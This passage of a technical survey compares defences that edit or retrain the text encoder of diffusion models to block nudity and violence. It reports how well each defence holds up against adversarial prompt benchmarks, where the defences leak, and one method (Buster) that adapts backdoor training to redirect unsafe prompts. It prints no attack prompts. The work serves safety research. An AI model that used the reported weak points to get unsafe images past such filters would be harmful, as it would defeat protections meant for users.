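Qiu and colleagues attribute the score for "person" to the encoder's attention, which has already spread the meaning of "nude" to the words after it. The score therefore describes the vector at a position, not the word in the prompt. This is the right measure for cleaning, because the vector for "person" does carry nudity and has to change. But an operator who reads the scores as a list of offending words would wrongly conclude that "person" is more than half as harmful as "nude". The score for "suit"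 could be misread in the same way, because its vector already contains the meaning of "birthday". E-Net then adds six more layers of attention, which can mix information between positions further.

A second difficulty is that the edit and the training loss both depend only on the product of the score and the toxic component. A score of 0.62 with a component of 0.6 produces the same change as a score of 0.31 with a component of 1.2. The loss does not determine the size of each factor separately, so two tokens with equal scores may be edited by very different amounts. The length of the whole subtracted vector would be a safer measure of how much the module changed a token.

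An explanation of this kind is faithful if it matches what causes the output. A standard check is to delete the highest-scoring token from the prompt, generate the image again, and compare the drop in unsafe detections with the drop after deleting a random token. Qiu and colleagues did not run this test. By their scores, deleting "person" from "a nude person" should make a considerable difference, but the remaining text would presumably still produce nudity. They also did not test the module with every score fixed at 1, which would show whether S-Net adds anything to what E-Net can do alone. The erasure results show that the edits work, but they provide little evidence that the scores identify the words responsible.

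Even a faithful score would apply to a token's whole vector, which may also hold harmless meaning. Methods based on sparse autoencoders try to separate the harmful meaning from the harmless. Other methods still work on whole tokens but replace the trained scorer with a different rule.

### Distance from a list of harmful concepts

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, avoid training altogether. The user writes a few phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The embeddings of these phrases form the columns of a matrix C, and every combination of the columns belongs to what the team calls the toxic subspace. The matrix

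P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

extracts the part of any vector that lies in this subspace, so I − P_C extracts the part that lies outside it.

To judge token i, SAFREE averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures the length of the part outside the subspace:

dᵢ = ‖(I − P_C) p̄₋ᵢ‖

where p̄₋ᵢ is the average without token i. If leaving a token out moves the rest of the prompt away from the toxic concepts, that token was probably pulling the prompt towards them. SAFREE flags it when dᵢ is more than 1% larger than the mean of the distances for the other tokens. This resembles a deletion test, but it removes the vector after encoding, when later tokens have already absorbed some of its meaning.

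SAFREE removes the toxic part of each flagged vector, then projects the remainder onto the space spanned by the prompt's leave-one-out averages to keep the new vector close to the prompt's meaning. It leaves all other tokens unchanged. During denoising, SAFREE uses the edited embedding for only some steps, and for more of them when the edit is large. It also weakens some low-frequency features inside the denoiser. Its results are therefore not due to the embedding edit alone.

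On Stable Diffusion v1.4, SAFREE lowered the ASR from 83.1% to 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell and from 98.7% to 38.4% on P4D, but only from 95.7% to 58.5% on MMA. CLIPScore was 31.1, against 31.3 for the unprotected model, and TIFA was 0.790, against 0.803. Unlike the Embedding Sanitizer, SAFREE also had a clear effect on newer models. It lowered the ASR on P4D from 70.9% to 28.5% for SDXL and from 71.5% to 27.1% for Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a diffusion transformer.

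One ablation comes close to the missing test of faithfulness. Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged vectors with null embeddings, which carry no content, instead of projecting them. The ASR fell to 43.0% on P4D and 51.2% on MMA, so the flagged tokens held a good deal of the harm. They did not run a control that replaced the same number of random tokens, so part of the effect may come from damaging the prompt. On MMA, null embeddings were safer than projection, which left an ASR of 59.7%. Projection mainly helped harmless prompts, with a CLIPScore of 31.1 compared with 30.9 for null embeddings.

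Individual images can change considerably even when average performance falls only slightly. With SAFREE set to remove Van Gogh's style, the vision-language model GPT-4o still recognised other artists' styles in 85% of cases, down from 95%. But the perceptual distance between these pictures and the unprotected model's was 0.31, compared with 0.05 for UCE.

A subspace of harmful concepts doesn't show what a safe vector should look like. In *PurifyGen*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2025) add a second list of clean concepts, such as "purity" and "modesty". They call a token risky if it is closer to the toxic list than to the clean one. For each risky token, they remove the toxic part and add the token's projection onto the clean concepts. In their example, "a man gets killed", only "killed" relates to murder. This example suits CLIP well because the unsafe word comes last, so no later word carries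 its meaning.

The reported ASRs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 are 12.6% on Ring-A-Bell, 37.7% on P4D and 55.3% on MMA, with a CLIPScore of 30.47. Testing each token for risk appears to matter, since purifying every token instead raised the ASR on Ring-A-Bell to 28.5%.

Cao and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on SAFREE, for which they list 29.5% on Ring-A-Bell and 41.2% on P4D. Both figures are higher than those in the SAFREE paper. Both figures and the FID listed for SAFREE are also identical to those for PurifyGen without its clean-concept step. The comparison may therefore not use SAFREE as published. Compared with SAFREE's original figures, PurifyGen is slightly worse on Ring-A-Bell, about equal on P4D and slightly better on MMA. The largest difference is on UnlearnDiffAtk, another adversarial set, where PurifyGen's ASR is 17.4% and SAFREE's is 28.2%.

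### Letting a classifier choose the edit

Methods based on concept lists need someone to describe the harm in a few phrases, whereas a classifier can learn it from examples. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small classifier on CLIP vectors for each category of harm. If a classifier flags a prompt as harmful, their method, PromptSan, uses the classifier's gradients to measure how sensitive its output is to a small change in each token's vector. It then adjusts only the most sensitive tokens, in ten small steps, to lower the classifier's harm score.

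On I2P with Stable Diffusion v1.4, PromptSan reduced NudeNet detections from 659 to 43, an erasure rate of 93.5%. This was with the strictest selection limit, which changed only a few tokens. Editing all the tokens left 71 detections, and an intermediate setting left 92. On harmless captions, PromptSan had a CLIPScore of 30.70, somewhat below UCE's 31.29.

A second version leaves the user's tokens unchanged and appends a trained sequence of 20 vectors to prompts that the classifier flags. During training, an image classifier helped select which of the 20 to adjust. This suffix reduced the detections to 38, slightly fewer than with direct editing, without identifying any word in the prompt as responsible.

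When Xie and colleagues combined the two versions, 47 detections remained if they edited the prompt before adding the suffix, compared with 201 in the opposite order. They suspect that the suffix misleads the text classifier, so the editing step no longer works properly. They also note that a prompt can pass the classifier and still produce harmful images. Any attribution based on the classifier's gradients has the same problem, because the gradients show what the classifier responds to, which may differ from what the denoiser responds to.

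*SafeGuider* applies a classifier to the end token alone. The classifier is a three-layer network trained on about 80% of a set of 19,860 harmless and adversarial prompts. A prompt that scores above 0.5 for safety goes to the denoiser unchanged. For any other prompt, SafeGuider deletes each token in turn, encodes the remaining text again and ranks the tokens by how much each deletion improves the safety score. It then searches combinations of deletions for a shortened prompt that scores at least 0.8 for safety and whose end-token vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The search keeps the six best candidates at each stage.

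This rule is the closest of those here to a real deletion test, because re-encoding the shortened prompt removes a word's influence from every row. However, it measures the effect on the classifier's score rather than on the image. The search is also cruder than editing the vectors, since it can only drop words and cannot replace them.

SafeGuider's headline ASR of 5.48% on the sexual prompts in I2P is the share of prompts that its classifier wrongly passes, not the share of images judged unsafe. The reduction in nudity detections is a better comparison with the other methods. It was 83.3% on those prompts and 81.7% on the sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell. SafeGuider has very little effect on harmless prompts because most of them never reach the search. The classifier flagged only 0.15% of COCO captions, and CLIPScore did not change. Adapting SafeGuider to FLUX.1 involved retraining the classifier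 for that model's T5 encoder, and the retrained classifier passed 6.44% of the sexual prompts in I2P.

*InGuard* (2026) assesses risk for the whole prompt instead of scoring each token. It averages the prompt's token vectors and classifies the result once for pornography, gore and protected characters or brands. It blocks prompts above a set level of pornography or gore before they reach the generator. The average is simple to compute with any encoder, but it doesn't show an operator which words caused the decision.

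### Gradients from a predicted image

All of these rules judge harm from the text, so they can miss harm that appears only when the denoiser draws the prompt. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, take the signal from the image side. Partway through denoising, the model's noise prediction already gives a rough estimate of the finished latent:

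ẑ₀ = (z − √(1 − ᾱ) · ε(z, c)) / √ᾱ

Here z is the noisy latent, c is the prompt embedding, ε is the predicted noise, and ᾱ is a number from the noise schedule that measures how much of the clean signal remains. A safety function g rates the estimated image. For nudity, it is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores, and for violence, it is the negative similarity to a text about violence. The method then changes the embedding in the direction that raises this rating:

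c ← c + ρ ∇_c g(ẑ₀)

Here ∇_c is the gradient with respect to the embedding, and ρ sets the size of the change. The denoiser continues with the new embedding, and the cycle can repeat at later steps. The method does not select tokens by rule in advance, because the gradient is large wherever a change would most affect the predicted image. This could help with innocently worded prompts such as "japanese body", but the team did not test such prompts.

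They tested whether the embedding is the right thing to change by also applying the same safety signal directly to the noisy latent. On COCO captions, changing the latent gave a CLIPScore of 29.97 and an FID of 26.90. Changing the embedding gave 31.14 and 22.00, compared with 31.96 and 23.22 for unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4. They argue that because a detector's score is only a rough measure of safety, pushing the latent towards a high score can produce images that the model would not normally make, while a changed embedding still has to act through the model. This is some of the better evidence for intervening on the text side, because the safety signal was the same in both cases.

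The method also works on newer generators. On violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, with GPT-4o as the judge, its strongest setting lowered the ASR from 89% to 30% on FLUX, from 88% to 32% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 96% to 23% on SDXL. CLIPScore fell by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The nudity results are harder to interpret because NudeNet both guides the edits and scores the resulting images. An edit could lower NudeNet's confidence without removing everything a person would object to.

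Na and colleagues also tested SAFREE on nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell. It left 64% of images unsafe, compared with 92% for the unprotected model and between 8% and 21% for their own method. The SAFREE paper reported 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell, and the PurifyGen paper lists 29.5%. These tests chose prompts and counted nudity differently, so the figures alone don't show which is right. Because results for the same method vary this much, a difference of ten or twenty points between two of these methods, taken from separate papers, is not good evidence that one is safer.

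### What the edits cost in time

The added time depends mostly on whether a method changes the embedding once or keeps working during denoising. The table gives times per image or prompt, except for Safe Text embedding Guidance, whose times are for a batch of four images. The hardware and settings differ, so only the increases are comparable between rows.

| Method | Without it | With it | Increase |
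|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Sanitizer (Qiu and colleagues) | – | nearly the same | close to zero |
| *SafeGuider* | 64.98 s | 76.85 s | 18% |
| PurifyGen (Cao and colleagues) | 6.78 s | 9.83 s | 45% |
| SAFREE (Yoon and colleagues) | 6.78 s | 9.85 s | 45% |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance (Na and colleagues) | 15.8 s | 23.9–50.8 s | 51–222% |

For SAFREE and PurifyGen, the time without the method is UCE's, because UCE's edited weights should run at the original model's speed. The projections are a few small matrix products, so most of SAFREE's extra three seconds probably comes from its work inside the denoiser. PurifyGen's similar time is harder to explain, because the steps described in its paper change only the embedding.

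SafeGuider's average time depends on what share of its users' prompts are harmful, because harmless prompts skip the search. When the team ran the search on every prompt, the total time rose to 87.60 seconds. PromptSan similarly takes ten gradient steps for flagged prompts and none for the rest. Xie and colleagues consider direct editing unsuitable where images have to appear quickly, which is one reason they developed the suffix.

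Safe Text embedding Guidance needs the most computation because it computes gradients back through the denoiser. Its fastest setting in the table left 21% of the nudity prompts unsafe, and the slowest left 8%. Memory use rose from 8.2 GB to 45.4 GB, more than most consumer graphics cards have. Lower numerical precision cut that to 22.8 GB with about the same safety.

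## Finding harmful features with sparse autoencoders

In the prompt "a nude person", the vector at "person" encodes both the person and the nudity, and a token score can only rate the two together. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate them. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, many of which match a concept that people can name. If one feature stands for nudity, a defence can remove it and keep the rest.

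### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate code. The methods here use the k-sparse version, which limits how many entries of that code can be active:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the vector at one token position, and z contains one activation per feature. W_enc, W_dec, b_pre and b_enc are learned. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of at most k directions plus a fixed offset. The autoencoder has more features than x has numbers. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, *Concept Steerers* uses 3,072 features for vectors of 768 numbers, with k = 32.

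The training loss contains no concept labels:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The first term penalises the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. The second term uses ê, an approximation of e built from features that have almost stopped activating, to keep those features in use. Because each vector must be reconstructed from only k directions, the network can lower its loss most by learning directions that recur across many prompts, and these often correspond to recognisable concepts.

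Suppose a vector is x = (2.9, 1.2, 0.1), the offsets are zero and k is 2. The features are "person" (1, 0, 0), "nudity" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "photograph" (0, 0, 1), with activations of 2, 1.5 and 0.1. TopK drops the smallest activation, so the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.9, 1.2, 0). Setting the nudity activation to zero and rebuilding the vector gives (2, 0, 0), which keeps "person" but loses the trace of "photograph". Subtracting the nudity part from the original vector instead gives (2, 0, 0.1), which keeps both.

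### Subtracting a concept's direction

*Concept Steerers* subtracts from the original vector. Its autoencoder works on the output of the tenth of the 12 layers in v1.4's text encoder, and the team trained it on the text of the I2P prompts. To find a direction for nudity, they encode a list of nine related terms, such as "naked" and "topless", and pass the resulting vectors through the autoencoder. At run time they add the result to the user's prompt with a negative strength λ:

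x′ = x + W_dec(λ · z_C)

Here z_C contains the activations for the list. The team set λ to −0.5 for I2P and −0.7 for adversarial prompts. A new concept needs only a new list, because the autoencoder stays the same.

This subtraction is less selective than removing one feature. The activations in z_C cover every feature that the list triggers, and the team switches off the top-k rule at this step because it discarded information needed for complete removal. The subtraction depends only on the list, so it changes a caption about sheep in the same way as a request for nudity.

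Steering did modest damage to images from harmless prompts. CLIPScore fell from 31.3 to 30.8, and FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67. When 22 people compared harmless images made with and without steering, they preferred each version about equally often (44.7% and 44.9%). Generation time rose from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds per image, compared with 4.24 seconds for SAFREE on the same hardware.

On I2P, the ASR for nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, but this overstates the method's effectiveness because the autoencoder had trained on the same prompts. The adversarial sets are a better test because they were not in its training data. On these, the ASR fell from 95.7% to 6.0% on MMA, from 98.7% to 2.0% on P4D, from 69.7% to 2.1% on UnlearnDiffAtk and from 88.1% to 7.0% on Ring-A-Bell. The paper describes its average of 4.28% as the best, but its table lists 1.68% for MACE, which modifies the denoiser's cross-attention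 layers. MACE had a much lower CLIPScore, at 28.7.

Violence was harder to remove. Even at the best layer, 43.7% of images from 750 violent Ring-A-Bell prompts still counted as violent. It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributes. The team reports that subtracting the list's own vectors, without the autoencoder, left some nudity or damaged the picture, but supports this with example images rather than counts.

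### Using the autoencoder as a classifier

A defence could avoid changing harmless prompts by first checking whether the target concept is present. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses one autoencoder for both the check and the removal. This autoencoder is much larger, with 524,288 features and k = 64.

They start by listing the features that respond most strongly to the target, taking each feature's highest activation across the target's tokens. They make the same kind of list for a set of harmless concepts and captions, then delete every feature that appears on both:

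F_erase = F_target \ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

Here F₁, F₂ and so on are the harmless lists, and the backslash means "without". For example, "nudity" and "person" both involve the human body, so a feature for the body should be removed. For several targets, the method combines their lists of remaining features without further training.

The method then multiplies the activations of the remaining features by a negative number and rebuilds the vector. A factor of −2 was enough for celebrities and artists' styles, while nudity needed −4. The check measures how far this moves the vector:

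error = ‖x − x̂′‖²

where x̂′ is the altered reconstruction. In the example above, a factor of −2 changes the nudity activation from 1.5 to −3, and the rebuilt vector is (0.2, −2.4, 0). The error is about 20.3. For a vector without nudity, such as (2, 0, 0.1), there is nothing to alter and the error is zero. In a real autoencoder it is small but not zero, because the reconstruction is imperfect.

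If the error is above a threshold, the altered vector continues through the text encoder. Otherwise the original vector does, so the prompt produces exactly the same image as it would without the check. The classifier is "zero-shot" because it is not trained on examples labelled by whether they contain the target.

After 50 celebrities were erased from v1.4, a face recogniser identified none of them, while pictures of 100 others showed no measurable change. On 10,000 real user prompts that were not in the training data, FID was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for the next best method. The autoencoder took about five milliseconds per prompt, less than 1% of generation time.

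For nudity, NudeNet detections on I2P fell from 743 to 18, an erasure rate of 97.6%. Ten of the 18 were male genitalia, up from seven with the unprotected model. Harmless captions also changed more than in the celebrity test, with CLIPScore falling from 31.02 to 30.42. A caption that passes the check keeps its original vectors, so some harmless captions must have failed it. Nudity probably has more in common with everyday descriptions of people than a celebrity's name does.

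Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack success rate was 12.61%, compared with 21.13% for the next best defence. However, the check and the removal use the same list of features, so a harmful prompt that activates none of them passes unchanged.

### What features add to token scores

Unlike a token score, a feature can show what kind of harm is present as well as where it is. For example, an autoencoder could show separate activations for the person and the nudity at "person" in "a nude person". An operator could then remove only the nudity, or treat nudity more strictly than violence, which the Embedding Sanitizer's single strength setting does not allow. Like a token score, though, a feature describes a position rather than a word, so a nudity feature at "person" does not mean that the word "person" caused it.

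*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that features affect the image, because it includes a comparison with randomly chosen features, a control missing for the Embedding Sanitizer's scores. Unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced 646 nudity detections on I2P. Suppressing random features in the text encoder left 598, while the full method, acting on the same number of selected features, left 5. Amplifying the selected features raised the count to 691.

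Sometimes a single feature has most of the effect. *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". It kept features that responded only to the first prompt in a pair, and ranked them by how often and how strongly they activated. Suppressing only the top feature reduced detections from the same baseline of 646 to 25.

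### Where the features fall short

**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder never copies a vector exactly, and large edits can produce vectors that the image generator has not seen in training. The clearest evidence comes from the denoiser, where *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders on erasing objects such as horses from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL-Turbo. Between 43% and 61% of the images had visible artefacts, compared with 1% to 2% without erasure. Two of the methods rebuild the vector and two add a direction to the original, but all four caused damage, so reconstruction error is not the only cause. The strength of the edit seems to matter too.

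The same autoencoders located the objects well. When the team used them only for detection, and replaced the affected patches with others from the same image's internal features, artefacts fell to between 8% and 22.5%. Text encoder edits may degrade images less, since the quality losses in *Concept Steerers* were small, but Tian and colleagues bypass their autoencoder on harmless prompts to avoid its reconstruction error.

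However, detection did not make the features robust to attack. SAeUron, one of the original methods, erased the object in 83.7% of cases without the attack but in 34.2% under UnlearnDiffAtk. With patch replacement, the rate fell from 84.6% to 28.3%.

**One concept across many features.** He and colleagues reduced the count from 25 to 17 by suppressing 20 features instead of one, so the top feature did not capture the whole concept. Adversarial prompts may exploit the part that remains. On P4D, their method left an ASR of 42.6%. *Concept Steerers* subtracts every feature that the same list of terms activates, and left 2.0%. Both used v1.4 and the same NudeNet threshold. The number of features may explain the gap on P4D, but the two methods performed about equally on Ring-A-Bell.

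In one test on language models, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found usable features for only four of eight concepts. In another, an autoencoder had three or four features each for Harry Potter and baseball. Erasing them did not reduce the model's accuracy on either subject, which shows that a feature can respond to a concept without controlling the model's performance on it.

**Features that overlap with harmless concepts.** In the example with three numbers, the directions for "person" and "nudity" are not at right angles, so subtracting nudity also reduces the component along "person" from 2.9 to 2. Shi and colleagues look for such overlap by removing the sensitive features, encoding the result again and noting which harmless features change most. They then subtract only the part of the harmful direction that is at right angles to those features. Here that part is (0, 1.2, 0), and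 subtracting it gives (2.9, 0, 0.1), which leaves the "person" component intact.

On v1.4, this left 5 detections with a CLIPScore of 31.33, almost the same as the unprotected model's 31.34. Direct suppression left 17 detections with a CLIPScore of 30.87. These figures are identical to those He and colleagues published for 20 features, so this may be a comparison with an earlier method rather than a test that changes only the projection. Shi and colleagues also subtract three times the remaining direction, and protecting the harmless features may allow such a strong edit.

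A larger autoencoder can reduce the overlap, but it does not always give a better defence. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) tested the language model Gemma 2 and found less overlap between concepts with about 65,000 features than with 16,000. Tian and colleagues also separated targets from harmless prompts better with more features. For *Concept Steerers*, however, the smallest autoencoder worked slightly better than the larger ones.

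The autoencoder learns numbered directions, and researchers decide after training what each one means. For He and colleagues, a "nudity" feature is one that separates the two halves of their 100 prompt pairs. They discarded two features that responded to both halves. But a feature that passes this test could still respond to harmless prompts outside the set. One of the pairs also treats a nude classical statue in a museum as an example of nudity, so the label can include art that an operator might want to allow.

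A label can also be too narrow. The search terms for violence were "violence, blood, bleeding", and all five of the published example pairs involve blood. Suppressing the resulting features lowered the ASR on I2P's violent prompts only from 40.1% to 17.7%, while suppressing the nudity features lowered the ASR on nudity prompts from 17.8% to 1.5%. *Concept Steerers* had a similar gap with the terms "violence, blood". Both methods may have found features for blood rather than for violence in general, which can also involve weapons, fights or threats.

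### From run-time edits to changed weights

Like the Embedding Sanitizer, an added autoencoder offers little protection if users can delete it. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection for open models in *Concept Acupuncturist*. They also found that SAeUron increased generation time on SDXL-Turbo by 73.3%. Delay is less of a concern for autoencoders in the text encoder, which run once per prompt instead of at every denoising step.

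They solve this by using the autoencoder only during training. They suppress the harmful features in the output of one cross-attention block, then train that block to produce the corrected output by itself. *PEAK* (2026) also uses sparse features to guide changes to a model's weights, and penalizes disturbing features outside the target. The finished generator needs no autoencoder, but the correction still depends on choosing the right features.

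## Retraining the text encoder to redirect unsafe prompts

Encoder alignment builds the safeguard into the text encoder's weights, so the finished model takes no longer to make an image. Qiu and colleagues did this indirectly when they trained a copy of the encoder to imitate their sanitiser. Other teams train the encoder on unsafe prompts directly, and most follow the same plan. They freeze the original encoder τ, train a copy τ′, and minimise a loss of roughly this form:

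L = D(τ′(p_s), τ(p_s)) + λ · D(τ′(p_u), t)

Here p_s is a harmless prompt, p_u is an unsafe one, D measures the distance between two embeddings, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts close to those the denoiser was trained on, and the second moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards a target t. The denoiser doesn't change, so when given an unsafe prompt, it generates an image from an embedding near t.

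The methods differ mainly in where they put the target t. A target close to the original request keeps most of what the user described but may also keep some of the harm, and moving it further away removes more of the harm but usually more of the request as well.

### A safe caption for every unsafe one

The most natural target is the same request without the harmful part. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, write this goal as

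τ′(p_u) ≈ τ′(c(p_u)) ≈ τ(c(p_u))

where c is an ideal cleaning function that removes the unsafe content from a sentence and leaves the rest. If the left half holds, the new encoder ignores the unsafe content. If the right half holds, the cleaned sentence keeps its original embedding, and Stable Diffusion can use the new encoder without any retraining of its own.

No such function exists, so the team instead started from harmless COCO captions and used a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a language model, to write an unsafe counterpart for each, covering twenty categories from hate to drug use. The harmless original serves as the anchor prompt. They paired each safe caption with a photograph and each unsafe one with a generated image. The resulting dataset, ViSU, contains 165,000 sets of these four items. The team released only the text and restricted access to verified researchers.

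Training combines four losses. Two of them use cosine similarity alone:

L_redirect = −cos(τ′(p_u), τ(p_a))

L_preserve = −cos(τ′(p_a), τ(p_a))

Here p_a is the anchor prompt. The other two losses are contrastive, like the one originally used to train CLIP. One applies to unsafe captions and the other to safe ones, and each pulls a caption towards the anchor's photograph and away from the other photographs in the batch. The team also trained CLIP's image encoder this way for uses such as image search, but Stable Diffusion needs only the text encoder. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small low-rank additions to them (rank 16), which is a cheap form of fine-tuning and probably cost less than the dataset.

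On Stable Diffusion v1.4, with five images per prompt, the retrained encoder reduced the share of images flagged by NudeNet or Q16 from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU's test prompts, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. The same language model wrote the ViSU test prompts and the training data, so the I2P result is a better guide to what real users would see. With the original encoder, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting had a flagged share of 13.5% on I2P, and adding the retrained encoder lowered this only to 13.0%.

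Poppi and colleagues tested how far the unsafe captions had moved by using each one to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images for its anchor's photograph. The right photograph came first for 8.0% of captions, up from 2.0% with the original CLIP, and appeared in the top ten for 46.9%, up from 24.8%. Many captions evidently moved towards their targets without getting very close.

### The nearest safe caption

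The caption pairs may be part of the problem. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ViSU caption about a deadly-looking gun on a table next to a child, which is paired with a safe caption about a bundt cake on a table next to fruit. To match that target, the encoder has to drop the child along with the gun. The contrastive loss makes this worse by pushing the unsafe caption away from every other safe example in the batch, including any that would be a better target.

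SafeR-CLIP ignores the partner that ViSU supplies and searches all the safe captions for the one nearest to the unsafe caption:

p_a = argmax_p cos(τ(p_u), τ(p))

For the gun caption, this finds "A kid sitting at a table with some food". The search runs once, before training. The team also replaced the contrastive redirection loss with one that involves only two images:

log(1 + exp(cos(τ′(p_u), v_u) − cos(τ′(p_u), v_a)))

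Here v_u is the original CLIP vector for the unsafe image and v_a is the vector for the anchor's photograph. Suppose the unsafe caption has a cosine of 0.3 with the unsafe image and 0.1 with the photograph. The loss is then about 0.80, and it falls to about 0.60 if training reverses the two values. The formula includes no other safe examples, so the loss doesn't push any of them away.

Training lasts nine epochs (passes through the data). The first epoch uses only the easiest pairs, those whose captions are already similar. The second adds moderately similar pairs, and the third adds the hardest. This order is meant to avoid large early changes that would disrupt the rest of the embedding space.

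On I2P with Stable Diffusion v1.4, the average unsafe score fell from 37.1% to 16.0%. Safe-CLIP, which the team retrained under the same settings, scored 16.1%, so the better-matched targets made almost no difference to safety on these prompts. The training settings may matter more, since Safe-CLIP scored 22.2% in its original tests, although the two teams combined the detectors differently.

SafeR-CLIP improved on Safe-CLIP by retaining more of CLIP's original ability. CLIP can classify pictures by comparing them with written labels, and the original model averaged 74.3% accuracy over eleven datasets. Safe-CLIP fell to 52.2% and SafeR-CLIP to 60.2%. Yousaf and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on ViSU's safe half with no redirection, and it scored 67.3%. About half of SafeR-CLIP's loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on this dataset, regardless of the redirection target.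 Classification also uses the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use, so these figures are only indirect evidence about generated pictures.

SafeR-CLIP also kept more of the scene. In a retrieval test like the one above, but with retrained baselines, it ranked the right safe photograph first for 27.9% of unsafe ViSU captions, compared with 14.5% for Safe-CLIP. On NSFWCaps, the team's own test set, the figures were 79.5% and 35.4%. The team chose the NSFWCaps pairs for their close similarity, which suits a method trained on close targets.

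### Anywhere but the old place

Both of these methods need a suitable safe caption for every unsafe one. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, do without a target altogether. They only ask that unsafe prompts end up far from where they started:

minimise L_u − λ · L_e

The utility distance L_u measures how far the embeddings of harmless prompts have moved from their original values. The effectiveness distance L_e measures the same thing for unsafe prompts. Because of the minus sign, training keeps L_u small and makes L_e large.

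For harmless prompts, the team uses the Euclidean distance between the new and old embeddings, which changes with both direction and length. For unsafe prompts, they define distance as −|cos|, the negative of the absolute cosine similarity between the two embeddings. This reaches its maximum of zero when the embeddings are at right angles. Suppose harmless prompts have moved by 0.5 on average and unsafe prompts still have a cosine of 0.9 with their old embeddings. With the default λ of 0.2, the objective is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68. If the cosine falls to 0.1 and the average distance for harmless prompts stays at 0.5, the objective drops to 0.52.

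An experiment without any training supports the focus on direction. Hu and colleagues changed finished embeddings by a fixed amount, either rotating or lengthening them. With a change of size 20, rotation removed 99.3% of the nudity from images for unsafe prompts, while lengthening removed only 35.7%. Both kinds of change altered images for harmless prompts a good deal, so L_u has to control both.

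Training can move an unsafe prompt's embedding away from its original position and still leave it somewhere harmful. In a simplified two-dimensional space, for example, a prompt for nudity might have the embedding (1, 0) and a prompt for gore (0, 1). If training swaps them, each new embedding is at right angles to its old one and L_e reaches its maximum, but each prompt now produces the other's harmful content. A real embedding has far more dimensions, and most directions at right angles to an unsafe prompt probably lead to something innocuous or meaningless. But the loss has no term that rewards those directions, so testing is needed to determine whether the new location is safe.

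The retrained encoder did well in tests on nudity. The team trained it for five epochs on 30,000 harmless and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where users share prompts. The two sets did not have to be paired. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, they measured a removal rate, which is like the erasure rate but averages each prompt's reduction.

| Unsafe test prompts | Removal rate |
|---|---|
| Civitai prompts not used in training | 0.990 |
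| Captions of pornographic images | 0.987 |
| I2P prompts that GPT-4o judged unsafe (229) | 0.990 |
| Short captions of sexual images | 0.994 |

Three of the four sets come from outside the training source, so the encoder learned more than one site's style. On adversarial prompts, the rate was 0.984 for SneakyPrompt, 0.992 for MMA and 1.000 for Ring-A-Bell. SneakyPrompt adapted its prompts by querying the retrained model, but none of these tests is a full white-box search like those used to test later encoder methods. All the results rely on NudeNet, a nudity detector, so they show that nudity disappeared but not whether some unsafe prompts now produce gore.

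SafeText changed images from harmless prompts less than any of the six other methods in the study. The team measured the change with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is zero for identical images. With the same prompts and random seeds, SafeText's images were 0.21 to 0.22 away from the original model's, compared with 0.50 to 0.51 for ESD, the next best method. The images changed much more when L_u used cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance. A larger λ removed more nudity, up to a point, but also altered harmless images more.

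### One chosen harmless target

The opposite approach is to send every unsafe prompt to the same place. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Buster*, borrow the idea from backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a model to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. In Buster, the trigger is unsafe meaning rather than a particular word, and the response is a picture of a cat. The loss follows the common plan closely:

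L = D(τ′(p_b), τ(p_b)) + 0.1 · D(τ′(p_u), τ("A photo of a cute cat"))

where p_b is a harmless prompt and D is based on cosine similarity. Unlike SafeText, this loss specifies a destination that is known to be harmless.

A backdoor can easily be triggered by the wrong feature. If most unsafe training prompts contain the word "naked", the encoder may learn to respond to the word alone. To discourage this, the team used ChatGPT to help write prompts that look alike but differ in meaning, such as a sentence that forbids running in a park without clothes. They trained the encoder on these prompts, harmless image captions, prompts from I2P and the message board 4chan, and artificial variants whose embeddings lie near those of the collected unsafe prompts.

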